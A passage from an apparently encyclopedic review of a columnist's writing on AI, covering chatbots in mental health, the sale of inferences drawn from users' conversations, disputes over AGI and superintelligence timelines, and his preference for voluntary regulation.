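The case for using simulated patients is stronger in training than in research. A student can practise a first conversation with a suicidal patient, handle it badly and try again without harming anyone. But chatbots tend to be cooperative, so the student may come to expect real patients to explain themselves clearly and accept good advice. In research, if a simulated therapist helps a thousand simulated patients, the result may only show how two chatbots talk to each other, and researchers would still need to try the method on people.

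Eliot started 2026 with a column on open-source models that are good at giving mental health advice. Part of the column reported a Stanford talk on building trustworthy AI for mental health by Sophia Ananiadou, who directs NaCTeM, a British research center for text mining (NaCTeM, 2026). Open models have a clear advantage in this field because a clinic can run them on its own computers, so patients' conversations need never reach a technology company.

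HMP Global's *Policymakers And Lawmakers Eyeing New Regulations To Restrict Monetization* (2026) summarises Eliot's column of 3 February 2026 on privacy. Eliot wrote that millions of people tell chatbots about their private troubles and may not realise that the companies can profit from what they share. User agreements often permit broad reuse of what people type. HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of medical records, generally doesn't apply when a consumer asks an ordinary chatbot for advice, and federal oversight of general-purpose AI is limited.

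His best point is that a company can infer from a user's conversations that they are anxious, or long for stability, and sell that conclusion to advertisers without selling the conversations themselves. Someone who has lost a job might tell a chatbot about sleepless nights and then see advertisements for expensive loans. The user would probably never connect the two. A law that banned only the sale of transcripts would not prevent this. In May 2022, Eliot had already asked whether people should have a legal right to know what AI has inferred about them.

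HMP Global describes the column as presenting a choice between "buyer beware" and new rules that would restrict the trade without losing the benefits of AI support. Eliot's own argument supports rules, because buyers cannot guard against something they have no way to detect. It would be better to restrict what companies may do with an inference than to stop them from making one, because a chatbot that infers despair can use the inference to suggest a crisis line, which should remain legal.

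### General intelligence and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches human ability across intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that exceeds it. Eliot often groups the two as "pinnacle AI". In *A Year's Worth Of Analyses And Insights About The Avid Pursuit*, his review of 2025, he answered "Not yet" to claims that the world was on the verge of pinnacle AI.

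This is his latest known position on timing. He may have meant only that AGI had not arrived, but he was answering a claim that AGI or superintelligence was close, so he seems to have been also denying that either was close.

People still dispute whether AGI has arrived. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it had. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, contrasted this claim with recent research papers that concluded the opposite and proposed new ways to measure progress. Huang has a commercial reason to be enthusiastic because AI companies run on Nvidia's chips. Without an agreed definition of AGI, neither he nor Eliot can settle the question by declaring an answer.

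The denial that pinnacle AI was close has held up less well. During 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts' views that superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop in which each system helps to build a better one. That date is the early end of a range, not the most likely date, but if the experts are right, pinnacle AI was already close when Eliot wrote his review.

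The proofs alone do not settle the question. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof, so a system can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. Much human work has no such check. A family lawyer who has to decide whether a client is telling the whole truth may not find out for months, if ever, whether the decision was right. An AI could therefore surpass every mathematician and still fall short of AGI on the usual definition. But mathematics is also among the most demanding intellectual work, and skill at it helps with AI research. After 2026, anyone who holds that AGI is still far off needs to explain what would slow progress rather than just answer "not yet".

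Eliot's estimate of the danger to humanity is unclear. He came closest to giving one in 2022, when he treated confinement as unsolved and accidents as inevitable. This suggests that he takes loss of control seriously, but he was writing about AI in general, with cars as the example, and gave no probability of catastrophe. His views on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue goals that people would approve of, are similarly general. In April 2022 he backed "human-centered AI", an approach that designs systems around people's needs, and wrote that "we need to make this happen". That statement gives a purpose but doesn't explain how to give a superintelligent system the right goals.

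Eliot wrote most favorably about voluntary regulation. In April 2022 he praised UNESCO's nonbinding agreement on AI ethics and welcomed the voluntary risk management framework that the US standards agency NIST was preparing for companies. When he wrote about binding measures, such as disgorgement or a right to know about inferences, he tended to pose a question. This fits the worry he expressed in his 2020 paper about regulating too early. But voluntary standards depend on companies having time to learn from mistakes and a reason to correct them, and a runaway loop of the kind Croxton describes might leave them little time.

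### Citations and criticism

Other writers mostly cite the column to report what Eliot wrote. HMP Global and DB Recovery Resources summarise his columns without judging them, and NaCTeM had an obvious reason to publicise an article that featured its director. Mintz uses Eliot's legal point in his own argument, but without testing that point. Mintz and NaCTeM both call Eliot "world-renowned", which is similar to the phrase "globally recognized" in Eliot's own biographies.

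Published criticism of Eliot's column is hard to find, and so is any reply from him. Benton's complaints are about Forbes contributors in general. Readers may find little to object to, but the column also gives critics few claims to dispute, because it surveys many opinions and ends by calling the subject tricky. Eliot's firmer claims, such as "not yet", deserve closer scrutiny.
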